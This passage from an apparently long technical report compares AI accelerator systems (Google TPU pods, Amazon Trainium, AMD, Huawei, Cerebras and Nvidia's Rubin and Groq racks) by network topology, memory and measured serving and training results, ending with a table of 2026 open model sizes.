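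Training a dense model mostly avoids the long routes. To add up gradients, for example, chips in a ring can each pass a partial sum to the next chip. A mixture-of-experts model is harder to run on a torus, because the router may send a token to an expert on any chip.

The cost is possible to estimate. Suppose every chip sends data evenly to all the others, and cut the torus in half across its longest rings. Half of each chip's traffic has to cross the cut, which severs each of those rings in two places. This gives an upper limit:

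sending rate per chip ≤ 8 × bandwidth of one link in one direction ÷ number of chips in the longest ring

insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) gives a link bandwidth of 9.6 terabits per second for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. If this is a chip's total in both directions, each of its six links carries 100 GB/s each way.

| Torus | Chips | Longest route | Limit per chip for evenly spread traffic |
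|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 6 hops | 200 GB/s |
| 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 12 hops | 100 GB/s |
| 8 × 8 × 16 | 1,024 | 16 hops | 50 GB/s |
| 16 × 24 × 24 | 9,216 | 32 hops | 33 GB/s |

In the GB200 rack, the limit is 900 GB/s for any number of GPUs up to 72. Across a full Ironwood pod, the limit is below 50 GB/s, the rate at which an H100 can send data out of its server.

Xu and colleagues estimate how much bandwidth a model's experts need. In their example, each accelerator in a group of 64 sends 512 tokens to DeepSeek-V3's experts, moving about 59 MB out and the same amount back. Finishing both transfers in 0.5 to 1 millisecond requires 117 to 235 GB/s per accelerator. A 64-chip torus can roughly provide this, but the larger ones in the table can't. So an Ironwood pod works as one machine of 9,216 chips for dense training, but for the experts of a model like DeepSeek-V3 it works more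 like many machines, each about the size of Nvidia's rack.

### Did large pods give Google a lead in sparse models?

Dwarkesh Patel suggested that large domains had put Google ahead, but Pope didn't confirm it. The idea can be partly tested, because if it is right, Google should have been able to serve sparse models sooner than labs with eight-GPU servers.

The hardware gave Google some advantage. A TPU v4 link carries 50 GB/s each way, so the formula gives 100 GB/s per chip across 64 chips. An A100 typically had 25 GB/s of bandwidth to other servers, which makes the TPUs' exchanges up to four times as fast. Across 512 chips, the advantage shrinks to a factor of two. Google's researchers also built large sparse models early. GLaM, from December 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters and used 97 billion of them per token.

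But Google's next flagship was PaLM, which is dense. OpenAI released GPT-4, reportedly a mixture of experts, in March 2023 and served it on eight-GPU servers. Google first described a flagship model as a mixture of experts when it announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. It may have used sparse models in its own products before then, but there is no public evidence that it served them before OpenAI did. The pods probably made such models cheaper or faster to serve, but we can't tell by how much without sizes or costs for Gemini.

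### Ironwood and two chips for two jobs

Google's pods shrank after 2023, then grew again in 2025. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 8,960 chips per pod for the TPU v5p of 2023, but 256 for Trillium, the sixth generation, with 32 GB per chip. A Trillium pod therefore has about 8 TB of HBM, a hundredth as much as a v5p pod. Ironwood returned to large pods in 2025, with 192 GB per chip and 1.77 petabytes (PB) per pod. That is enough to store the 4-bit weights of Kimi K3 more than a thousand times, so Google can't have based the pod's size on a prediction of how large a model would be.

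In April 2026 Google announced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and serving (TPU 8i). Amin Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google had anticipated the growth in demand for inference several years earlier. The specifications come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026); the last three rows are calculated from those specifications.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
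|---|---|---|
| Chips per pod | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active |
| HBM per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| FP4 petaFLOP/s per chip | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM per pod | 2,070 TB | 295 TB (active chips) |
| Multiply-and-add pairs per FP4 weight read | 483 | 294 |
| Time to read all HBM once | 33 ms | 33 ms |

The second-to-last row is the hardware part of Pope's batch-size rule. For a model of a given sparsity, the serving chip reaches full arithmetic speed with a batch about 60% as large as the training chip needs. A provider can therefore serve fewer users at once, or give each user faster answers, while leaving less arithmetic capacity unused. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that most of the audience at Google's talk correctly picked the chip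 with more HBM stacks as the one for inference.

The two chips also have different networks. The 8t keeps the torus, while the 8i uses a network called Boardfly. Gupta and Mugazambi write that a torus imposes a "latency tax" when any chip may need to reach any other, as in a mixture-of-experts model. With 1,024 chips, the longest route is 16 hops in a torus and seven in Boardfly.

Boardfly links four chips on each board. Eight boards, each linked directly to the other seven, form a group of 32 chips, and optical switches connect 36 groups. Each board has 16 outside connections and uses 11 within its group. The remaining five per board give each group 40 links, enough for at least one to each of the other 35 groups. The longest route is presumably three hops within the first group, one between groups and three within the last.

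Kimi K3 requires 184 exchanges per token, so the delay from each hop can add up. If each hop took half a microsecond, a figure chosen only for illustration, 16-hop routes would add about 1.5 milliseconds to every token and seven-hop routes about 0.6. Google expects up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy work.

Google has been vague about the size of the models it had in mind. Vahdat writes that Google based the bandwidth of Virgo, the 8t's scale-out network, on the needs of "trillion-parameter training" and sized the 8i's SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models. One chip's SRAM could hold DeepSeek-V3's KV cache for about 5,500 tokens.

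In November 2026 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest TPU on general sale. The page also listed an 8i Max with double the arithmetic speed, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of the 8i. Vahdat (2026) announced the 8i Max in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* and put the number of TPU customers at nearly 100.

### Amazon: from a torus to a switch

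Amazon's Trainium chips changed similarly. The late-2024 Trn2 UltraServer joins 64 Trainium2 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus. Each chip has 96 GB of HBM, for a total of 6.1 TB. An Amazon vice president quoted in TechPowerUp's *Amazon AWS Announces General Availability of Trainium2 Instances* said Trainium2 was built for the largest generative AI workloads, but didn't name a model size.

A year later the Trn3 UltraServer joined up to 144 chips with 144 GB each. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* describes a switched network that connects every chip to every other at 2 TB/s per chip, twice the bandwidth of the previous generation. Amazon advertises 4.4 times the arithmetic speed of a Trn2 UltraServer, and about half of that gain comes from more than doubling the number of chips.

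Amazon did name a target for this machine, saying on the same page that frontier models are moving to trillions of parameters and contexts of more than a million tokens. The context length explains more of the memory than the parameter count does. A trillion parameters at 8 bits take 1 TB, or 5% of the UltraServer's 20.7 TB. A million-token conversation with DeepSeek-V3, which has an unusually small cache, takes 70 GB, so about 220 such conversations would fill the rest of the usable memory.

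Anthropic is the most important outside user. Amazon (2025) names it among customers that cut their training and inference costs by up to 50% with Trainium. In October 2025 Amazon said that Project Rainier, a cluster it had built for Anthropic, contained nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is also a large customer for Google's TPUs, so at least one leading lab runs its models on domains of very different sizes. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of those models, so outsiders can't check how well they fit either machine.

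In December 2026 Amazon released the weights of its own model, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) call its design very conservative in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. Each of its expert layers has the same number of experts as one in DeepSeek-V3 and uses the same number per token.

*AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 and up to 2,200 on a new system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip for decode. The new chip holds its data in SRAM instead of HBM. At 2,200 tokens per second, each token takes 0.45 milliseconds. Reading all of Ergo's weights from the HBM of a full UltraServer would take 1.6 milliseconds at 8 bits and about 0.8 at 4 bits, so a service with large batches couldn't reach that speed from HBM without drafting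 several tokens ahead. Amazon plans to extend the scale-up domain to 1,152 chips with Trainium4 in 2027, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

### AMD: more memory per chip, then a rack

AMD kept eight GPUs per server and put more memory on each one. Its MI300X of December 2023 had 192 GB, so a single GPU could hold a 70-billion-parameter model in BF16. An eight-GPU server had 1.5 TB, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, a model that Meta had to spread over two H100 servers. In 2024 Meta said it was serving all live traffic for that model on MI300X.

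The links inside the server were weaker. Xu and colleagues describe them as a full mesh, which ties bandwidth to fixed pairs of chips. Each MI300X has seven links of 64 GB/s in each direction, for a total of 448 GB/s. That is about the same as an H100's 450, but any two GPUs can use only the one link between them. A mesh works well when traffic is spread evenly over all eight GPUs. If one GPU holds a popular expert and must send a lot of data to one neighbor, the other links can't carry any of that traffic unless the software routes it through other GPUs.

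The MI355X of 2025 raised memory to 288 GB, and AMD advertised that a single GPU could support a model with 520 billion parameters. At 4 bits these take 260 GB, or 90% of the memory, so the figure describes capacity, like Nvidia's 27 trillion for the GB200 rack. Eight of the GPUs have 2.3 TB, enough for Kimi K3's weights, although the GPUs went on sale a year before the model came out. At 8 TB/s per GPU, the server would take 23 milliseconds to read those weights, which limits each user to about 43 tokens per second. AMD could therefore fit models of nearly 3 trillion parameters in memory without a large domain, but speed was still a problem.

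AMD adopted Nvidia's domain size for Helios, a rack that joins 72 MI455X GPUs through switches. AMD planned to deliver the first racks in the second half of 2026, and describes Helios as designed for trillion-parameter training. It kept its emphasis on memory per chip, giving each GPU 432 GB of HBM at 19.6 TB/s. The rack therefore has 31 TB, 50% more than Nvidia's Rubin rack. Each GPU has 3.6 TB/s of bandwidth to the others, the same figure Nvidia first announced for Rubin.

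### Huawei: many weaker chips

US export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced chip factories, so it makes up for slower chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025 and also sold as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators. Each has less than a third of the BF16 speed of a GPU in the GB200 rack. Together they reach 300 petaFLOP/s and have 49 TB of HBM, compared with 180 petaFLOP/s and 13.8 TB for the rack.

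Huawei's CloudMatrix fills 16 racks, which are too far apart to connect with copper cables. Xu and colleagues describe its network as fully optical, with two layers of switches, whereas Nvidia had kept to copper. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the CloudMatrix draws about 560 kilowatts, more than four times as much as Nvidia's rack. Huawei accepted much higher power use to build a large domain with the chips available to it.

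The best-documented large model on the machine is DeepSeek-R1. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had spread the model's experts over 160 accelerators, with one expert per layer on each of their 320 dies. DeepSeek-AI had used the same layout on 320 GPUs with slower links. Each Huawei accelerator generated 1,943 tokens per second when users had to receive a token at least every 50 milliseconds, and 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. In SemiAnalysis' test of the same model at 25 tokens per second per user, a GPU in the GB200 rack generated about seven times as many tokens per second as Huawei's accelerator did at the 50-millisecond limit. That comparison exaggerates Huawei's disadvantage, because the Nvidia test came a year later, used FP4 instead of 8-bit arithmetic and had shorter contexts.

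Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion total and 39 billion active parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed, apparently in ordinary servers rather than in a CloudMatrix. Both of these models have fewer than a trillion parameters, while a CloudMatrix could hold 33 copies of K3's 4-bit weights. Huawei made the CloudMatrix that large more to make up for its weak chips than to run giant models.

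Huawei has announced a far larger successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026. It joins 8,192 chips with 144 GB of memory each, about 1.2 PB in total.

### Cerebras

Cerebras makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, and the model sizes it advertises depend on memory outside that processor. In 2021 it said that one CS-2 machine could train a model with 120 trillion parameters, though the wafer had only 40 GB of SRAM. An external unit would store the weights in up to 2.4 PB of memory, or 20 bytes per parameter, and stream them onto the wafer one layer at a time. For the CS-3 of 2024, Cerebras advertised 24 trillion parameters, with up to 1.2 PB outside the wafer. Streaming can work for training, where each layer processes a lot of data before the next one arrives. For fast serving, Cerebras keeps the weights in SRAM. Each wafer has 44 GB, so Kimi K3 would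 need 34 wafers for its weights alone.

### Memory per domain across makers

| Year | Machine | Chips | HBM per chip | HBM per domain | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 4,096 | 32 GB | 131 TB | Torus |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | Switch |
| 2023 | Google TPU v5p | 8,960 | 95 GB | 851 TB | Torus |
| 2023 | AMD MI300X server | 8 | 192 GB | 1.5 TB | Mesh |
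| 2024 | Google Trillium | 256 | 32 GB | 8.2 TB | Torus |
| 2024 | Amazon Trn2 UltraServer | 64 | 96 GB | 6.1 TB | Torus |
| 2024 | Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 192 GB | 13.8 TB | Switch |
| 2025 | AMD MI355X server | 8 | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | Mesh |
| 2025 | Nvidia GB300 rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | Switch |
| 2025 | Amazon Trn3 UltraServer | 144 | 144 GB | 20.7 TB | Switch |
| 2025 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 128 GB | 49 TB | Two layers of switches |
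| 2025 | Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 192 GB | 1,770 TB | Torus |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | Switch |
| 2026 | AMD Helios rack | 72 | 432 GB | 31 TB | Switch |
| 2026 | Google TPU 8i | 1,024 active | 288 GB | 295 TB | Boardfly |
| 2026 | Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 144 GB | 1,180 TB | Huawei's Unified Bus |
| 2026 | Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 216 GB | 2,070 TB | Torus |

(The years are those of launch or announcement, and the 2026 entries for Google, AMD and Huawei are announced specifications. Memory follows the makers' labels. Google counts in binary gigabytes, so an Ironwood pod has about 1.9 PB in decimal units.)

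The memory totals in the table are a poor guide to speed. Three of the machines have the same 20.7 TB of HBM, but the GB300 rack reads it at 576 TB/s, the Trn3 UltraServer at 706 and the Rubin rack at 1,400. Tom's Hardware notes that the UltraServer's 144 Trainium3 chips match the FP8 speed of the GB300's 72 GPUs. In FP4 the GB300 is about three times as fast. Yet Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than the GB300 in SemiAnalysis' serving benchmark. For the largest domains, the total is an even poorer guide to how quickly one user gets an answer, because a provider would normally divide a pod of 9,216 chips among many copies of a model.

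## 2026: Nvidia's Rubin rack, its design and its measured gains

Nvidia's 2026 rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 20.7 TB of HBM, the same as the 2025 GB300 rack, so it cannot hold a larger model at the same precision. Nvidia focused on making the GPUs faster at reading memory, doing arithmetic and sending data to each other.

| Per GPU | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 |
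| HBM bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s (first announced as 22) | 2.4 (2.8) |
| Dense FP4 arithmetic | 15 petaFLOP/s | 35 petaFLOP/s | 2.3 |
| Links within the rack, both directions | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s (first announced as 3.6) | 1.7 (2.0) |
| CPU memory | 240 GB | 750 GB | 3.1 |

The extra bandwidth comes from HBM4, which has twice as many data lines per stack as the previous generation of memory. Rubin could have had more memory capacity, since AMD put 432 GB on its competing GPU.

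Nvidia also advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for inference, but the 35 petaFLOP/s figure for dense arithmetic is safer to use, because the higher one depends on compressing data while the model runs. Rubin can, for example, drop two of every four attention scores, which doubles the speed of the next multiplication. Ibarra and colleagues point out that Nvidia has published no accuracy data for this, and that discarding half of the scores "is not obviously free".

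Nvidia also reduced the delay of each exchange between GPUs. That delay was several times longer on Blackwell than on Google's and Amazon's chips, according to Ibarra and colleagues. A Rubin GPU can count pieces of data as they arrive, so the sending and receiving GPUs need fewer messages to confirm that a transfer is complete. Such small reductions matter for a model like Kimi K3, which needs 184 exchanges per pass.

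The mechanical changes address problems customers had with the first racks. Rubin's compute trays have no internal cables, and NVIDIA says assembling one takes about five minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half for Blackwell. Technicians can replace a tray of link switches while the rest of the rack keeps running.

### Reading large models faster

Ian Buck of Nvidia said in a 2026 talk that the company designed Vera Rubin as a platform for inference and for agents, which are programs that call a model many times to complete a task. He said the platform also supports large-scale training. Andy730 published a Chinese translation of the talk as *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*. The analyst Peddie reached a similar conclusion about the design in *Rubin makes inference a rack probem*.

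The GB300 rack could host the same multitrillion-parameter models as the Rubin rack, but Rubin runs them faster. Nvidia's description of the GPU therefore isn't quite right about capacity when it calls HBM4 "critical for hosting multitrillion-parameter models". A sparse model with 10 trillion parameters, stored in Nvidia's FP4 format at 4.5 bits per weight, takes up 5.6 TB, or 27% of the HBM in either rack. The GB300 rack needs 9.8 milliseconds to read the model once, which limits each user to about 100 tokens per second. The Rubin rack needs 4 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 250. Rubin can therefore read a model 2.4 times as large in the same time.

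In *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform*, Nvidia describes the industry as approaching mixture-of-experts models with ten trillion parameters. It projects that Rubin could train one on 100 trillion tokens in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 generation. For serving, Nvidia uses a much smaller model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, and projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack.

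The training formulas give a rough idea of the cluster Nvidia had in mind. Nvidia doesn't state how many parameters the model uses per token, but at Kimi K3's sparsity it would be about 370 billion. Training would then take 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If each Rubin GPU sustained 35% of its dense FP4 speed, finishing in 30 days would require about 7,000 GPUs, or 97 racks, although ten racks could hold the training state. Training in FP8 would take roughly twice as many GPUs. The model would also train on about 270 tokens per active parameter, far more than Chinchilla's 20, so Nvidia evidently assumed that the developer would favor cheap serving.

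### Long contexts

Agents resend a growing history of instructions, code and results with every call. NVIDIA (2026) describes agent sessions from a new benchmark in which the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A 200,000-token context needs 14 GB of KV cache in DeepSeek-V3, which stores 70 KB per token, and more in most other designs.

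The GPU memory available for these caches hasn't grown since the GB300, but the CPU memory has. The rack's 36 Vera CPUs can have up to 54 TB of memory, three times as much as the CPUs in the Blackwell racks. That can hold the caches of about 7,700 idle DeepSeek-V3 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, up from about 2,500. The CPU memory is about 30 times slower than the rack's HBM. Nvidia also sells a flash storage system that can hold petabytes of cache for a group of racks.

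Rubin's attention shortcuts also help with long contexts. When a model generates a token, the work of comparing it with earlier tokens grows with the length of the context, while the work of multiplying by the weights stays the same. Faster attention would have been of little use in a chip meant only for larger models with short contexts.

### Three bits per weight

Rubin can hold a larger model in the same memory because it can multiply by weights that take about 3 bits each, compared with 4.25 in the MXFP4 format that Kimi K3 uses.

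In this format, the software divides each weight matrix into blocks of 8 by 64, or 512 weights, and chooses eight values for each block. It stores these values in a small lookup table and stores each weight as an index into that table, which takes only three bits. The GPU looks up the values during the multiplication, so it never has to write a decompressed copy of the weights to memory.

Each value in the table takes 8 bits, so the table adds 64 bits per block:

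3 + 64 ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits per weight

For Kimi K3, Ibarra and colleagues calculate:

2.8 trillion weights × 3.125 ÷ 8 = 1,094 GB

The weights take about 1,488 GB in MXFP4, so the new format saves 394 GB. In the new format, they would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six, not counting KV caches, and the full rack could read them in about 0.8 milliseconds instead of 1.1.

Eight values are fewer than the 16 codes that 4 bits allow, but the software can place them wherever a block's weights are concentrated. FP4 has fixed spacing, which a scale can only stretch or shrink. However, Nvidia's version of FP4 adjusts its scale for every 16 weights, while the new format uses one table for every 512. Ibarra and colleagues expect the accuracy to depend on how the software chooses the values and whether developers train the model with the format in mind.

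The format also slows multiplication, because the GPU multiplies in FP8 after the lookup. If FP8 runs at half the speed of FP4, as it does on Blackwell, the hardware part of Pope's batch-size rule falls from about 460 to 180. The format therefore helps most with small batches, because with large ones the slower multiplication would add more time than the faster reading saves.

### The Groq racks

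Nvidia sells a second rack, the Groq 3 LPX, that can work alongside the Rubin rack to give even faster answers. It has 256 SRAM-based chips of a type that the startup Groq developed. In its March announcement, NVIDIA (2026) lists 128 GB of SRAM for the rack and 640 TB/s of bandwidth between the chips. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so the 256 chips together have less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU.

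Nvidia says the LPX is optimized for trillion-parameter models with contexts of a million tokens, and promises up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt. A trillion parameters take 500 GB even at 4 bits, so they would need four LPX racks, and Kimi K3 would need 12. The claim makes more sense for the combined system, where Nvidia says GPUs and Groq chips jointly compute every layer for every token. The GPUs presumably handle attention and keep the KV caches, which are far too large for the SRAM, while the Groq chips handle weights that every token needs quickly. Amazon's pairing of Trainium3 with an SRAM chip follows the same general idea.

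The best-known result so far is for a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the combined system generated 3,400 tokens per second with this model at a context of 100,000 tokens, which Nvidia described as four times as fast as the nearest competitor. The model's 31 billion parameters take 62 GB at 16 bits and fit in a single LPX rack. The result shows that the system is very fast when the weights fit in SRAM, but it is weak evidence for the trillion-parameter claim, because a model that size has to be spread over several LPX racks or read partly from HBM.

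Nvidia had originally planned to pair Rubin with a different chip, the Rubin CPX, which was designed for prefill. It was promoting the CPX in September 2025, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* quotes an Nvidia director as saying that every $100 million invested in such chips could generate $5 billion in revenue. Six months later, the Vera Rubin platform's seven chips and five racks included the Groq chip, which speeds up decode, but not the CPX.

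One possible reason is the growth of agents. An agent's prompt mostly repeats what the model has already read, so the machine can reuse the stored KV cache. In *AgentX*, a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions, more than 95% of prompt tokens are already in the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). That leaves less than a twentieth of the prefill work, but the GPUs still have to read the long cache at every decode step. Nvidia may also have had commercial reasons, such as the chance to use Groq's technology.

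### The CoreWeave test

Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports that in July 2026 Nvidia advertised about ten times as many tokens per megawatt for the Rubin rack as for Blackwell, at a tenth of the cost per token. The first measurements came from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. It tested a pre-production rack from Dell that was not networked to other racks.

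CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 on single-turn requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It used separate GPUs for prefill and decode, spread the model's experts across many GPUs, and used speculative decoding. To calculate efficiency, it divided the number of output tokens alone by the power of all the GPUs, including those doing prefill.

At about 150 tokens per second per user, the Rubin rack generated ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack, but the GB200 results were from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues converted their own July 2026 measurements of the Blackwell racks to the same basis and found much smaller gains for Rubin.

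| Tokens per second per user | Gain over the GB200, 2025 software | Gain over the GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | under 3× | about 2× |
| 100 | | about 2× |
| 150 | about 10× | |
| 200 | about 6× | about 4× |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4× |
| 350 | GB200 can't reach this speed | GB300 can't reach this speed |

(Gains are in output tokens per second per megawatt.)

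A twofold gain at ordinary speeds is close to what the specifications imply, since both bandwidth and arithmetic rose about 2.4-fold and a Rubin GPU uses more power. The same hardware improvements could also explain the larger gains at high speeds. At 200 tokens per second, each pass can take at most 5 milliseconds, ignoring drafted tokens. Suppose that a GB300 spends 3 of those milliseconds reading weights and waiting for the links, regardless of the number of requests, and that Rubin spends half as long. That leaves 2 milliseconds on the GB300 and 3.5 on Rubin for the work that each request adds. If Rubin does this work 2.4 times as fast, it can handle 4.2 times as many requests. At 50 tokens per second, or 20 milliseconds per pass, the same assumptions give only a 2.6-fold gain.

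The same arithmetic explains why the ratio jumps at the end of the GB300's range. At 300 tokens per second, the GB300 has hardly any time left for other requests, so almost any faster machine would beat it by a wide margin. Ibarra and colleagues attribute the 5.4-fold gain at that speed to the GB300 being barely usable there.

They consider the 2025 baseline fair in one respect, because both machines were new when CoreWeave tested them and Rubin's software should improve as Blackwell's did. But programmers had to rewrite their low-level code for Blackwell because Hopper's wouldn't run on it, whereas Rubin can run Blackwell's code unchanged. Rubin's first results already benefit from more than a year of tuning, so Rubin may have less room to improve than the GB200 had in 2025.

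The choice of DeepSeek-R1, on the other hand, probably understates Rubin's advantage, because the model's weights fill only about 2% of the rack's memory at 4 bits. Ibarra and colleagues argue that Rubin's bandwidth and CPU memory should help more with multi-trillion-parameter models, such as Kimi K3, and with long agent sessions.

### Results on newer models

Nvidia's own tests on agent sessions show much larger gains. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times the GB300 rack's throughput per megawatt when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the AgentX sessions. The model has more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1, and the contexts are many times longer than in CoreWeave's test.

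The MLPerf Endpoints benchmark of November 2026 offers more detail. MLPerf is a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, and the Endpoints version also consists of agent tasks. NVIDIA gives these figures for Kimi K3, with the Rubin result still provisional:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
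| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the others.)

Rubin's advantage is 11-fold per kilowatt and 28-fold per GPU. The hardware alone can't account for that. Each Rubin GPU handled 32 requests at a time while each GB300 GPU handled one, yet both have the same 288 GB of HBM. Memory bandwidth doesn't explain it either. The 48 GB300s can read all of K3's weights in about 4 milliseconds, fast enough for some 250 tokens per second, and they delivered 56. (The benchmark's speed seems to include the wait for the first token, which would account for some of the difference.)

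Software is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. In *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's MI355X beat the GB300 rack over part of the range, although the MI355X has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the GB300 and works in groups of only eight. That would be surprising if the GB300's software for K3 were well tuned. SemiAnalysis also warns that the gap between two generations in such a chart is partly "a generation gap in engineering attention". That warning is about the H100 generation, for which nobody had yet written the code that K3 needs, but it applies here too.

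The results support Nvidia's claim that Rubin is better suited to large models and long contexts than CoreWeave's test suggested. It is hard to say how much better until someone has tuned both racks equally well for the same model. The twofold gain on DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide to the hardware, because programmers had spent more than a year tuning that model for Blackwell.

### Training

MLPerf also measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. The tests are short versions of real training runs and last minutes rather than months. NVIDIA (2026) reports Rubin's first results, from November 2026:

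| Model | Type | GPUs | Gain per GPU over the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2× |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion (reinforcement learning) | Mixture of experts | 64 | 1.4× |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | Mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2, 70 billion (fine-tuning) | Dense | 72 | 1.5× |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Dense | 72 | 1.6× |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5× |
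| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 128 | 1.4× |

In the DeepSeek-V3 test, 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300 GPUs took 8.03 minutes. Rubin was 1.94 times as fast, fairly close to the 2.3-fold increase in FP4 speed. The new hardware sped up the other tests much less.

The largest model gained the most, but the second largest gained only 1.4-fold, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The Qwen test ran on far fewer GPUs and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. DeepSeek-V3 spends a lot of its time exchanging data between experts, so it should benefit from Rubin's faster links as well as its faster arithmetic.

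Nvidia's projection that Rubin can train the 10-trillion-parameter model with a quarter as many GPUs requires a fourfold gain over the older GB200. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in the previous round of tests, the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. Multiplying that by Rubin's measured gain over the GB300 gives about 3.1. This estimate is rough, because the 1.6 is a maximum and the software changed between rounds, but it suggests that the fourfold claim is optimistic rather than unreasonable. A model with 15 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 would also rely more on communication between racks, where Nvidia doubled the bandwidth.

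Rubin lost little efficiency when training spread across more racks. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 training time from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of 97%. Nvidia still used GB300s for its largest run, on 10,240 GPUs. A thousand GPUs is a small number for frontier training, and these results don't show how efficient Rubin is at the scale of the 7,000-GPU estimate.

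### From first racks to volume production

Customers received Rubin racks in quantity much sooner than they had received Blackwell racks. As shipments began in August 2026, Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems the following quarter, about a fifth of its data-center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

On December 1, Buck said that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, the fastest production increase in the company's history. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, calculates that this amounts to 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 stacks of HBM4 a month, and adds that the first production rack reached a customer within a month. By the estimate above, 72,000 GPUs is about ten times the number needed to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month.

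## 2026: how large the leading models are and how much compute trained them

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, so the developers of open models publish the number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish theirs, as Xu and colleagues note, and most of the sizes quoted for GPT, Claude and Gemini models are outsiders' guesses.

### Open models

The table lists open models from 2026. The last column assumes 4.25 bits per weight, the format of Kimi K3, for every model so that they can be compared.

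| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Weights at 4.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 1,488 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 25 | 1,275 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 850 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 20 | 584 GB |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 | 366 GB |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 23 | 211 GB |
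| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 18 | 170 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 151 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 21 | 66 GB |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 10 | 64 GB |

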